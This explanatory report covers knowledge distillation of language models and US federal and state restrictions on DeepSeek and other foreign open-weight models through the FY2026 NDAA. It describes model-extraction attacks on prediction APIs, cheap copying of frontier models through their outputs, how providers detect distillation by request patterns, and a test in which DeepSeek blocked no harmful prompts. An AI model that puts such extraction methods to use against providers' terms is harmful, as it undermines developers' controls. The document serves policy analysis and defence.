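# Controls on AI model distillation and on government use of foreign open-weight models

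## How distillation and open-weight release work, and where each can be controlled

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Open-weight release means publishing a trained model as files that anyone can download and run. Since 2025 the United States has tried to stop foreign developers from distilling its leading models, and to keep the downloadable models that may result, most of them Chinese, out of government systems. How much either effort can control depends on who holds a model, who can only send it questions, and how much can be learned from its answers.

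### Calling a model and holding it

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight, and training adjusts billions of these weights until the outputs improve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. The software that runs a model is comparatively short and much of it is public, so whoever holds the weights has, for practical purposes, the model. A file of 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

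The companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access to the models. People can use them through an app, or connect their own software through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection for sending requests to a hosted model. According to *Create chat completion*, a page of OpenAI's technical documentation, the customer's program sends the name of a model and a list of messages, which can include instructions, questions, images and files, and receives a response. Since every prompt arrives on the provider's machines, the provider can record it, refuse it, close the account or swap the model for another. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that API providers can monitor usage but see little of what customers do with the answers.

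A model is open-weight when anyone can download its weights, whatever the licence permits. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code, though people often call them "open source". Someone who has downloaded a model can run it, or make a derivative model by retraining it, compressing it, merging it with another or training away its refusals. The developer sees none of this. Tse and colleagues observe that a company can publish a closed model later but cannot take back an open release.

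### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token. A reader of the finished text sees only the tokens that were drawn, without their probabilities.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained student models on the teacher's probabilities because the way a teacher ranks wrong answers carries information about how it generalizes. In their example, an image classifier is very unlikely to label a photograph of a BMW as a garbage truck, but still many times more likely to do so than to label it as a carrot. A student that reproduces these relative probabilities learns something about which things resemble each other.

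The trouble is that probabilities so close to zero barely affect training. The remedy was to divide every score by a number T, the temperature, before converting it into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary calculation. A higher T flattens the distribution, which makes the small probabilities large enough to use in training. Teacher and student both run at the higher temperature during training, and the finished student runs at T = 1.

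Training then works to shrink a loss, a number that measures how far off the student is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common modern form:

$$L = \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{teacher}}_T \,\|\, p^{\text{student}}_T\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p^{\text{student}}_{1}\big)$$

The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the soft-label loss. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The CE term (cross-entropy) is the hard-label loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct token, y. The number α sets the balance between the two losses, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the hard labels. The soft labels'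 influence on the student weakens as 1/T², so the soft-label loss is multiplied by T² to keep the balance from shifting when the temperature changes.

A simple example shows what soft labels add. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The student already gives the right answer the same probability as the teacher does, but it ranks the two wrong answers in the opposite order.

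| Next token | Teacher's score | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 3 | Student's score | Student, T = 1 | Student, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| Sydney | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% |

The hard-label loss is −ln 0.950, or 0.051. A student identical to the teacher would have the same hard-label loss, but the soft-label loss at T = 3 distinguishes the two. Canberra contributes nothing, Sydney contributes 0.245 × ln(0.245/0.090) = 0.245, and Tuesday contributes 0.090 × ln(0.090/0.245) = −0.090. The sum is 0.155, and multiplying by T² = 9 gives 1.39. With α = 0.9, the total loss is 1.26 for this student and 0.005 for a perfect copy. The hard-label loss pushes Sydney's probability down, because only Canberra counts as correct, while the soft-label loss pushes it up.

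Real vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens, so storing a score for every token at every position of every training text would take a lot of space. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) therefore keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens at each position, a common way to save storage.

In another variant, on-policy distillation, the student produces the text and the teacher scores it token by token. *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains that conventional distillation trains the student on text it would rarely have produced on its own, whereas on-policy distillation corrects the text it does produce, including its mistakes. The standard version requires the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher did not write. A developer that holds the teacher's weights can compute them, as can anyone who has downloaded an open-weight teacher, but an API customer usually cannot.

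### Training on the teacher's written answers

API customers receive text from the model. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the practical reality of distilling from proprietary models such as GPT-5 or Claude. Some of OpenAI's older models can also return the probabilities of up to 20 likely tokens at each position, but posters in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* report that newer ones return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

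The usual method is then plain fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model on new examples. The distiller sends a large number of prompts, stores each prompt with the teacher's answer, and trains the student to make those answers more probable. For a prompt x and an answer of n tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln q\big(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

where q is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The sum runs over the answer only, not the prompt. This is the hard-label loss from before, with the teacher's choice standing in for the correct answer.

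In the toy case, the API returns only "Canberra", so the student's error about the relative likelihood of "Sydney" and "Tuesday" goes uncorrected. In 1,000 draws at the ordinary temperature, the teacher would answer "Sydney" about 47 times and "Tuesday" about twice. This recovers the ranking, but it takes 1,000 requests for one position in one text. Better sampling methods need fewer requests. *OmniOPD* (2026) replaces the teacher's exact probabilities with estimates from random samples, and reports that this method clearly beats plain fine-tuning on mathematics and competitive programming, and frequently beats on-policy distillation that uses the teacher's full scores. Withholding probabilities therefore makes copying less precise and more expensive, but does not prevent it.

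A student model can also learn much more from long answers than from short ones, which is why reasoning traces matter. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 might first write that 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then that 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then that 147 = 7 × 21, and then answer 21. A student trained on the trace gets a correction at every token of the working instead of only on the final number, and the method shown in the working also applies to other pairs of numbers.

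Developers now mostly hide, summarize or encrypt these traces. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for Claude, states that no setting returns the raw trace and that customers receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy that only Anthropic's servers can read. The final answer must remain readable because customers are paying for it.

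Besides supplying answers, a teacher can write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts. The grades then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Results from fine-tuning on answers have varied a good deal, though Bengio and colleagues cite capable students that needed as few as 1,000 examples.

### Why developers distill their own models

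Distillation began as a way to make large models practical to use, not to copy competitors. Hinton and colleagues observe that training can take months and an enormous amount of computation, while a product must answer many users quickly and cheaply. It therefore makes sense to train a large, slow model and then transfer what it has learned to a small one. *ALRA* (2026) likewise describes distillation of language models as a way to lower the cost per answer and use less memory, with as little loss of performance as possible.

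Most large developers distill their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says that frontier labs (the developers of the most capable models) routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the smaller models in the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3 family learned from the larger ones in two ways. In one of them, the smaller model wrote text and then learned to match the larger model's scores on it.

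The student does not have to be smaller than the teacher. *Miles v0.1* describes a run in which the teacher was a copy of the student after five extra steps of reinforcement learning. It reports that distillation alone can cut the length of a student's responses by more than half, making them cheaper to produce, with no reliable change in accuracy.

Authorized and unauthorized distillation use the same technique, so the presence of distillation in a model's training does not show that anyone acted improperly. Distillation is unauthorized when the teacher model's owner forbids it, usually in the terms of service. US agencies call such distillation "malicious" and Anthropic calls it "illicit". Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly advance the best models. It can, however, spread their capabilities to other models.

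### Three ways to use a foreign model

Suppose an office in the United States wants to use a model from a Chinese developer that has published the weights. It can use the developer's own app or API, use an American cloud company that has downloaded the weights and offers the model as a service, or download the weights and run the model itself, which is called self-hosting. The model may be identical in all three cases, but the prompts go to different places.

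| Way of using the model | Who runs it | Who can read the prompts | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app or API | The developer | The developer, and any authority able to compel it | Record or refuse requests; change or withdraw the model |
| Weights on a domestic cloud | The cloud company | The cloud company, within the terms of its contract | Offer a new version, which the host may ignore |
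| Weights on one's own machines | The user | The user | Offer a new version, which the user may ignore |

Self-hosting is the strongest option for confidentiality. Bengio and colleagues list control over sensitive data among the benefits of open weights, since the data doesn't have to go to a third party's servers, and Tse and colleagues add that self-hosting works where there is no reliable internet connection. It is also the most demanding option, because the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise. A small office may therefore find the cloud service the only practical choice. An organization can also self-host on rented servers, but then it has to trust the server provider as well.

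The table needs two qualifications. Weights do not send messages by themselves, but a self-hosted model can still pass information out if the software around it gives it access to a web browser or an email account. Keeping prompts in-house also does not change how the model behaves. The downloaded weights still contain whatever training put into them, including any slant on some subjects or any weakness that an attacker can exploit.

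The user may also not know which of the three applies, because a vendor can build a foreign model into a product that shows only the vendor's brand.

### Three points of control

A company might buy a million answers from an American model, fine-tune a student model on them and publish the student's weights. A contractor might then download the weights and build them into a tool for a federal agency. Someone could intervene at three points in this process.

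**Access to the teacher's outputs.** The teacher's owner has the most control at this stage because every request passes through its servers. It can check who its customers are, refuse some countries, limit volume, watch for suspicious patterns and make the outputs less useful for training. A single request for training data looks much like any other, but Anthropic says distillers can be identified by their pattern of requests, such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extraction on a similar scale, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. The owner has no technical control over the outputs once they leave its servers.

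**Circulation of the finished weights.** The developer can change the student model or shut it down while it sits on the developer's own servers, but loses that control once the weights are published. Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can remove a file. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual users, but anyone determined can look for a copy saved or uploaded elsewhere. Cloud companies can decline to offer the model as a service, but users can still host it themselves.

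**Purchase by government.** As a customer, a government can decide what its own employees and contractors run without banning the model for anyone else. It can do this however the model was made, so it doesn't have to prove distillation. Its rules can cover all three ways of using a model: it can block an app on official phones, refuse a cloud service, or require a contractor to leave certain weights out of a product. To apply the last rule, the agency has to know which model is inside the product and, if that model is a derivative under a new name, which model it came from.

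## What copying a model through its answers yielded, 2015 to early 2025

Restricting access to a model's answers helps its owner only if other developers could learn a lot from those answers. Research findings on this changed considerably over ten years. In 2016, researchers copied simple commercial prediction models almost perfectly. In 2023, models trained on ChatGPT's answers seemed to pick up its style but little of its ability. By January 2025, small models trained on long reasoning traces scored close to the model that produced the traces on some mathematics tests.

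### From compressing a model to extracting one

The 2015 thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* credits Hinton and colleagues with the term "knowledge distillation" and lists earlier work from 2005 and 2006 under names such as "model compression".

In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 when it learned from the correct labels alone, and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the smaller network's training data. It answered "3" too rarely as a result, but after they adjusted a single setting to correct this, it recognized 98.6% of the threes in the test. Since it had never seen a 3 in training, it must have learned the shape from the probability of "3" that the large network gave to images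 of other digits.

Here the same people held the teacher, the student and the training data. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, asked what a paying outsider could do. Amazon, Google and smaller companies had begun to host customers' prediction models, and some let the owner of a model charge others for each prediction. Most of these services returned a confidence value with every answer. For logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features of the input, the confidence p is

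$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

Here x is the list of d features, w is the list of their weights and β is a constant. The attacker chooses x and receives p, so each query gives one linear equation in the d weights and β. Almost always, d + 1 random queries are enough to solve for all of them, so a model with two features takes three queries.

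The attack extracted a digit-recognition model from Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. A related method, for models that work through a tree of yes-or-no questions, needed 4,013 queries on another service, BigML. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The researchers had trained the originals themselves as stand-ins for a victim's models. BigML charged between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 queries, so the attack there would have cost between $0.40 and $20. When the confidence values were hidden, other attacks still produced copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

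A large language model has billions of weights, too many to solve for in this way, so outsiders turned to distillation.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, March 2023) showed how cheaply a model could be trained on another model's answers. Starting from 175 human-written tasks, the team had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write more tasks and answer them, producing 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B, which has 7 billion weights, on these examples for three hours on eight GPUs, at a cost of less than $100. Five team members compared answers from the resulting model and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred the new model's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

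Taori and colleagues cautioned that their test was small. They also showed the model wrongly naming Dar es Salaam, rather than Dodoma, as the capital of Tanzania. They allowed only academic use of the model, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using OpenAI's model to develop competitors.

Other groups soon reported similar results, and many people in the industry concluded that closed models would lose their advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of the data came from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, so the researchers could gather it without sending OpenAI any requests.

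About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. The results were less impressive on tests with known answers. Training on general conversations lowered the students' scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Training on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test raised those scores considerably.

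| Student | Before imitation | After general conversations | After test-like questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted examples narrowed the larger student's gap with its teacher from 11 points to 4. On coding and general knowledge too, training on more conversations improved scores little or not at all, while using a larger base model (the model before fine-tuning) improved them steadily.

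The crowd workers had mostly been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time, the most heavily trained student 81%, and a second answer from ChatGPT itself 83%. In one example, the student explained an algorithm in the same layout and confident tone as ChatGPT but got everything wrong.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to bring out knowledge it already has. They acknowledged that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and only plain fine-tuning. Their results also did not rule out two approaches, copying a narrow skill and starting from a better base model, and the successes of 2025 used both.

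### DeepSeek's distilled models

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, wrote a long reasoning trace before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did the same and showed its traces. Governments banned DeepSeek's products in response. The release also included six smaller models, which were more important for distillation than R1 itself.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made its six distilled models. DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 answer each question in a large set several times, and kept the answers that were correct and readable. This yielded about 600,000 examples of reasoning, mostly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, then fine-tuned four Qwen models from Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta on the whole set. It did not use reinforcement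 learning on these six models.

The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher, 671 billion weights) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
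| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The reinforcement-learning row is the most informative comparison. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-weight base model for more than 10,000 steps without a teacher, and the resulting model scored 25.6 points lower on AIME than the distilled version. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) later also reported that distillation did better, with only a small number of examples. The two methods also work well together, and *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning after distillation added about 7 points on average.

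The gains could be narrow. The smallest student model beat GPT-4o by almost 20 points on competition mathematics but trailed it by 16 on science questions.

How close the students come to R1 also depends on the test. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts at each. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, lists the Qwen 32B student at 58.3% on AIME 2024, below DeepSeek's figure of 72.6%. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' release, it lists 49.6% for the student and 70.0% for R1. That 20-point gap is substantial, but the student's score is still strong for a model about one-twentieth the size of R1.

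### Learning from a thousand examples

Muennighoff and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how little training data would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions and obtained a reasoning trace and an answer for each from an experimental Gemini model, whose API returned the traces at the time. They removed faulty examples and questions that two Qwen models could already solve, then chose 1,000 of the remaining examples across about 50 fields, favouring long traces. Training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on these examples took 26 minutes with 16 GPUs.

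Its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, against 60.0% for the teacher. Budget forcing, in which the software added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning so that it would continue, raised the score to 56.7%. Training produced a smaller gain on GPQA Diamond, from 49.0% to 56.6%, which fits the 2023 finding that imitation is poor at supplying facts.

Selection mattered more than quantity. Training on a thousand random examples gave 36.7% on AIME. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, but the test has too few problems to show that this was a clear improvement over the chosen thousand. The examples did not all have to be right, since only 53.6% of the chosen answers were correct.

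A week later the team replaced the Gemini traces with R1 traces for the same 1,000 questions. The new student scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025, about the same as DeepSeek's own 32B student in that comparison, which was trained on 800 times as many examples. The starting models differed slightly, because only the team's had already been trained to follow instructions.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggested this happened because the base model had already been trained on so much reasoning that the examples merely activated an ability it had. Later researchers tested that idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. The share of problems a model solves at least once in, say, 256 attempts measures what it can solve at all, while its score on a single attempt measures how reliable it is.

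*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared two students with their shared base model of 1.5 billion weights. The first learned reasoning patterns from data that contained no new knowledge. Its accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 60% to 68%, but its lead over the base model disappeared as the number of attempts grew. The second, DeepSeek's smallest student of R1, solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512. The difference was only four problems, but *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) also found a consistent advantage for the student with 7 billion weights. So training on a large set of traces from a stronger teacher can add to a model's abilities, while a small set may mostly activate abilities the model already has.

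Among other things, student models learn from their teachers to keep trying. *ReJump* (2025) found that each solution a distilled model tries is less likely to succeed than one from its base model, but the distilled model gets more problems right because it tries more solutions, and more varied ones, before it answers. Longer reasoning also goes with higher scores under budget forcing, which controls how long a model reasons. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found this link in models with and without distillation, and attributed it mainly to the lower scores models get when their reasoning is cut short.

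### What the data would cost

DeepSeek's dataset makes it possible to estimate the price of copying on that scale. It contains 804,745 examples, with an average of 5,355 tokens:

$$804{,}745 \times 5{,}355 \approx 4.31\ \text{billion tokens}$$

API prices differ widely. At $10 per million output tokens, the data would cost $43,100. At $2 it would cost about $8,600, and at $60 about $259,000. These figures cover only the examples DeepSeek kept. A buyer who had to discard three attempts for each one kept would pay four times as much, or about $172,000 at $10 per million.

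*DeepSeek-R1* puts the computing cost of R1's training at $294,000, including $10,000 for making this dataset, at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The saving from buying the data could therefore be large or nonexistent, depending on the price and the share of attempts discarded. But the $294,000 excludes earlier experiments on smaller models and the training of the base model, which used 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,400 times as many as the dataset contains. DeepSeek also describes two approaches that it tried and abandoned, and a distiller can skip that kind of research.

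The thousand-example method is far cheaper. The chosen examples contain 4.7 million tokens, which would cost $47 at the same assumed price. But the team first had to generate all 59,029 traces to choose from, at an average of about 3,600 tokens each, which brings the cost to about $2,100. Training took 7 GPU-hours, or $14 at DeepSeek's rental price. These estimates assume an API that returns full traces, which most no longer do. In 2026 Anthropic compared training on full traces with training on summaries.

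### What distillation does not supply

Alpaca started from Meta's LLaMA, while DeepSeek's six distilled models and the models trained on a thousand examples started from Qwen or Llama models. In each case, another company had trained and published the base model. A distiller without a strong base model has to train or download one, and the open-weight releases of 2023 and 2024 made downloading easy.

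Base models may have been trained on answers from other companies' models. DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-R1* that it did not deliberately add OpenAI's outputs to its base model's training data, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. To check whether reasoning could develop without such answers, it applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen mathematics model released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. This shows that reasoning can develop without copying, though at a much lower level than in the distilled students.

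A better teacher does not always produce a better student. Muennighoff and colleagues got worse results with traces from Claude 3.7 than with traces from R1. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites evidence that small models can struggle with the traces of stronger reasoners. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), a specialist with 8 billion weights taught a student of the same size better than a model with 14 billion weights did.

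Safety training does not reliably carry over from a model to its copies. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers produced less toxic text as they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did. DeepSeek used a safety reward in R1's reinforcement learning, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek documented no such training for the models distilled from R1.

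Distillation alone also tends to leave a student at or below its teacher's level. Gudibande and colleagues describe the teacher's ability as a rough upper bound, and none of DeepSeek's six students outscored R1 on the tests above. A developer can take a student further by adding reinforcement learning, but that requires computing power, as does serving the finished model to users. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the existing limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

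## 2025: bans on DeepSeek on government devices and the first defence statute

DeepSeek published R1's weights and also offered the model through its own app and website. By late January 2025 the app was the most downloaded in the United States, according to Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Governments responded within days, mostly by keeping the app off official devices. In December, Congress went further and barred defence contractors from using any DeepSeek model in their work for the Pentagon, including copies downloaded to their own machines.

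### Federal agencies

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund, and American officials worried that the Chinese government could obtain whatever users typed into the app. The Navy acted first, with a memo on 24 January telling service members not to download, install or use the DeepSeek model "in any capacity", for work or personal use. Four days later the Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking DeepSeek on the Pentagon's networks, after reports that employees had used it on government devices for about two days.

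Around 30 January, the House of Representatives told its staff not to install DeepSeek on House devices or use it for official business. A day later, NASA issued a ban covering its devices, networks and data. In March, Commerce Department bureaus told their staff of a similar ban, according to a Reuters story that The Citizen published as *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*.

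Under the Navy's memo, a sailor who ran R1's weights on a home computer would break the rule, because that is still using the model. The House's rules would allow a staff member to do this if the computer did not belong to the House and the use was not official.

Ewart and Nomura (2025), in *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025*, told University of Idaho employees that the Energy Department now prohibited DeepSeek's models, including the downloadable ones, on department devices, on equipment bought with department money and on anything connected to department networks, even indirectly. To stay eligible for federal research funding, the university blocked DeepSeek's website and API on its networks and told staff to delete any copies they had downloaded.

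The Department of Energy still allowed some research on DeepSeek. Its national laboratories ran controlled tests of the model, and an official said the department might approve some of the useful features they found, according to FedScoop's *Department of Energy national labs studied DeepSeek, and ‘positives’ may be approved*.

### Texas, New York and Virginia

Texas was the first state to act. On 31 January, Governor Greg Abbott added DeepSeek to a list of technologies that state employees and contractors may not use on state devices or on personal devices they use for work. *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2025) described the listed technologies as apps, but the list also applies to developers. The state's technology department had not said whether "DeepSeek" included the open-weight model, and McLarty (2025), in *Updated Prohibited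 Technology Guidance*, told the members of the Texas A&M University System to assume that it did.

The university system also began blocking DeepSeek's domains through DNS, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses. The block cuts off DeepSeek's website and can stop the app from working, but it does not affect a copy of the weights stored on a laptop or an American cloud company that offers the same model at its own address.

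New York followed on 10 February, when Governor Kathy Hochul banned downloads of the DeepSeek app on state-owned devices and networks, StateScoop reported. The ban did not formally cover the State University of New York (SUNY), but SUNY told its state-operated campuses to prohibit DeepSeek on their systems and to set up a process for approving research use.

Virginia's order came a day later. The Governor of Virginia's *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025) bars the DeepSeek app and any other application from the company on state equipment and state wireless networks. The ban on state equipment extends to contractors. Anyone who had installed the app on a government device had one day to delete it.

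The order gives four reasons:

- Researchers had found code in the app that could send login details to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the United States bars from operating there.
- The iPhone version could send data unencrypted.
- DeepSeek had left a database exposed, with more than a million lines of sensitive information, including users' chats.
- In tests by Cisco, the model failed to block any of the harmful prompts.

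Only the last of these is a property of the model itself, so it would also apply to a downloaded copy. The other three concern the app or DeepSeek's servers.

The order does not say whether a file of weights counts as an "application". Virginia Tech's *Commonwealth of Virginia Executive Order restricts access to DeepSeek* (2025) applies the ban to the website and the app and refers people who work with downloaded language models to the university's research computing office. Another state university obtained a limited exemption to study DeepSeek and conduct security research, according to Christopher Newport University's *Use of DeepSeek on Campus*.

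More than a dozen states had banned DeepSeek on their equipment by August, a University of Idaho official said in The Argonaut's *University of Idaho bans DeepSeek on campus* (2025). Idaho was not among them, but it already required vendors to certify that the Chinese government did not own or operate them. A rule like that can stop a state from buying DeepSeek's hosted service, but it is less useful against the free weights, which can be downloaded without a vendor.

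### Other countries

South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked access to DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). South Korean app stores also stopped offering the app, according to a headline in TechRadar's *More US government departments ban controversial AI model DeepSeek*. Both measures restricted DeepSeek's own service but not its published weights.

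Australia, Italy and Taiwan had already acted against DeepSeek by 6 February, and France, Ireland and Belgium were considering bans, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices*. Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government systems. That wording is broad enough to include a downloaded model. Taiwan told public agencies not to use the service.

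Italy's data protection authority acted against the service that DeepSeek offered to the public, rather than its use on government devices. According to Paganini's *Texas bans DeepSeek and RedNote govt devices*, the companies behind DeepSeek replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European rules did not apply to them.

The University of British Columbia, in Canada, distinguished most clearly between the app and the weights. It blocked the app on its network because of privacy and security concerns, but listed the downloaded model among the alternatives staff and students could use. Using the downloaded model keeps data away from DeepSeek but does not change the model's behaviour.

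### The bills of 2025

Members of Congress introduced several bills in the same weeks. On 29 January, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, proposed a bill to cut off AI trade between the United States and China. According to Inside Government Contracts, the bill could effectively ban both private and government use of DeepSeek's models in the United States.

The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act was much narrower. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 7 February. The Senate version covered the DeepSeek app and any successor app or service from High-Flyer or a company it owned, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. It gave the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for removing these products from executive agencies. In March the two House sponsors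 urged state governors to adopt similar bans, and 21 state attorneys general asked Congress to legislate, according to Digital Watch's *US bans Chinese AI LLM DeepSeek from government devices*.

The No Adversarial AI Act would have covered more developers. Its sponsors introduced it in both chambers on 25 June, according to EcomCrew's *Bipartisan Bill Would Permanently Bar Chinese AI From U.S. Federal Agencies*. It called for a public list of AI from foreign adversaries, updated at least every 180 days. The owner of a listed product would be able to get it removed by certifying that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it, subject to a review. Agencies would have to "review and consider" excluding AI from the listed suppliers, according to Congress Docket's *To protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI*, but the ban would not be automatic.

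None of these bills had become law when Congress finished its annual defence bill in December. According to Lawfare, most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has passed as part of that annual bill. Two sections of the 2025 bill dealt with DeepSeek. The Department of Homeland Security did not order civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek until October 2026, and it did so under an older law.

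### What the defence act prohibits

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. Section 1532 applies to the Pentagon and its contractors, and section 6604 to the intelligence agencies.

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (text in AGORA) defines "covered artificial intelligence" as "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". The definition also covers AI developed by High-Flyer, by any entity that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, and by any entity in which High-Flyer directly or indirectly holds a stake of at least 20%.

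A second category, the "covered artificial intelligence company", is far larger. It consists of companies that produce or provide AI models or applications and meet at least one of these conditions:

- The company is on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list.
- It has its domicile in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
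- One of those countries has ownership, control or influence over it that nothing has mitigated, as determined by the Secretary of Defense.

The act requires the Secretary to remove DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's AI, but only to consider issuing guidance for the larger category.

| | Section 1532: DeepSeek and High-Flyer | Section 1532: other covered companies | Section 6604: intelligence agencies |
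|---|---|---|---|
| What it targets | Any AI they developed, and successors | AI that the Secretary determines to be a national security risk | The DeepSeek app, and any successor app or service |
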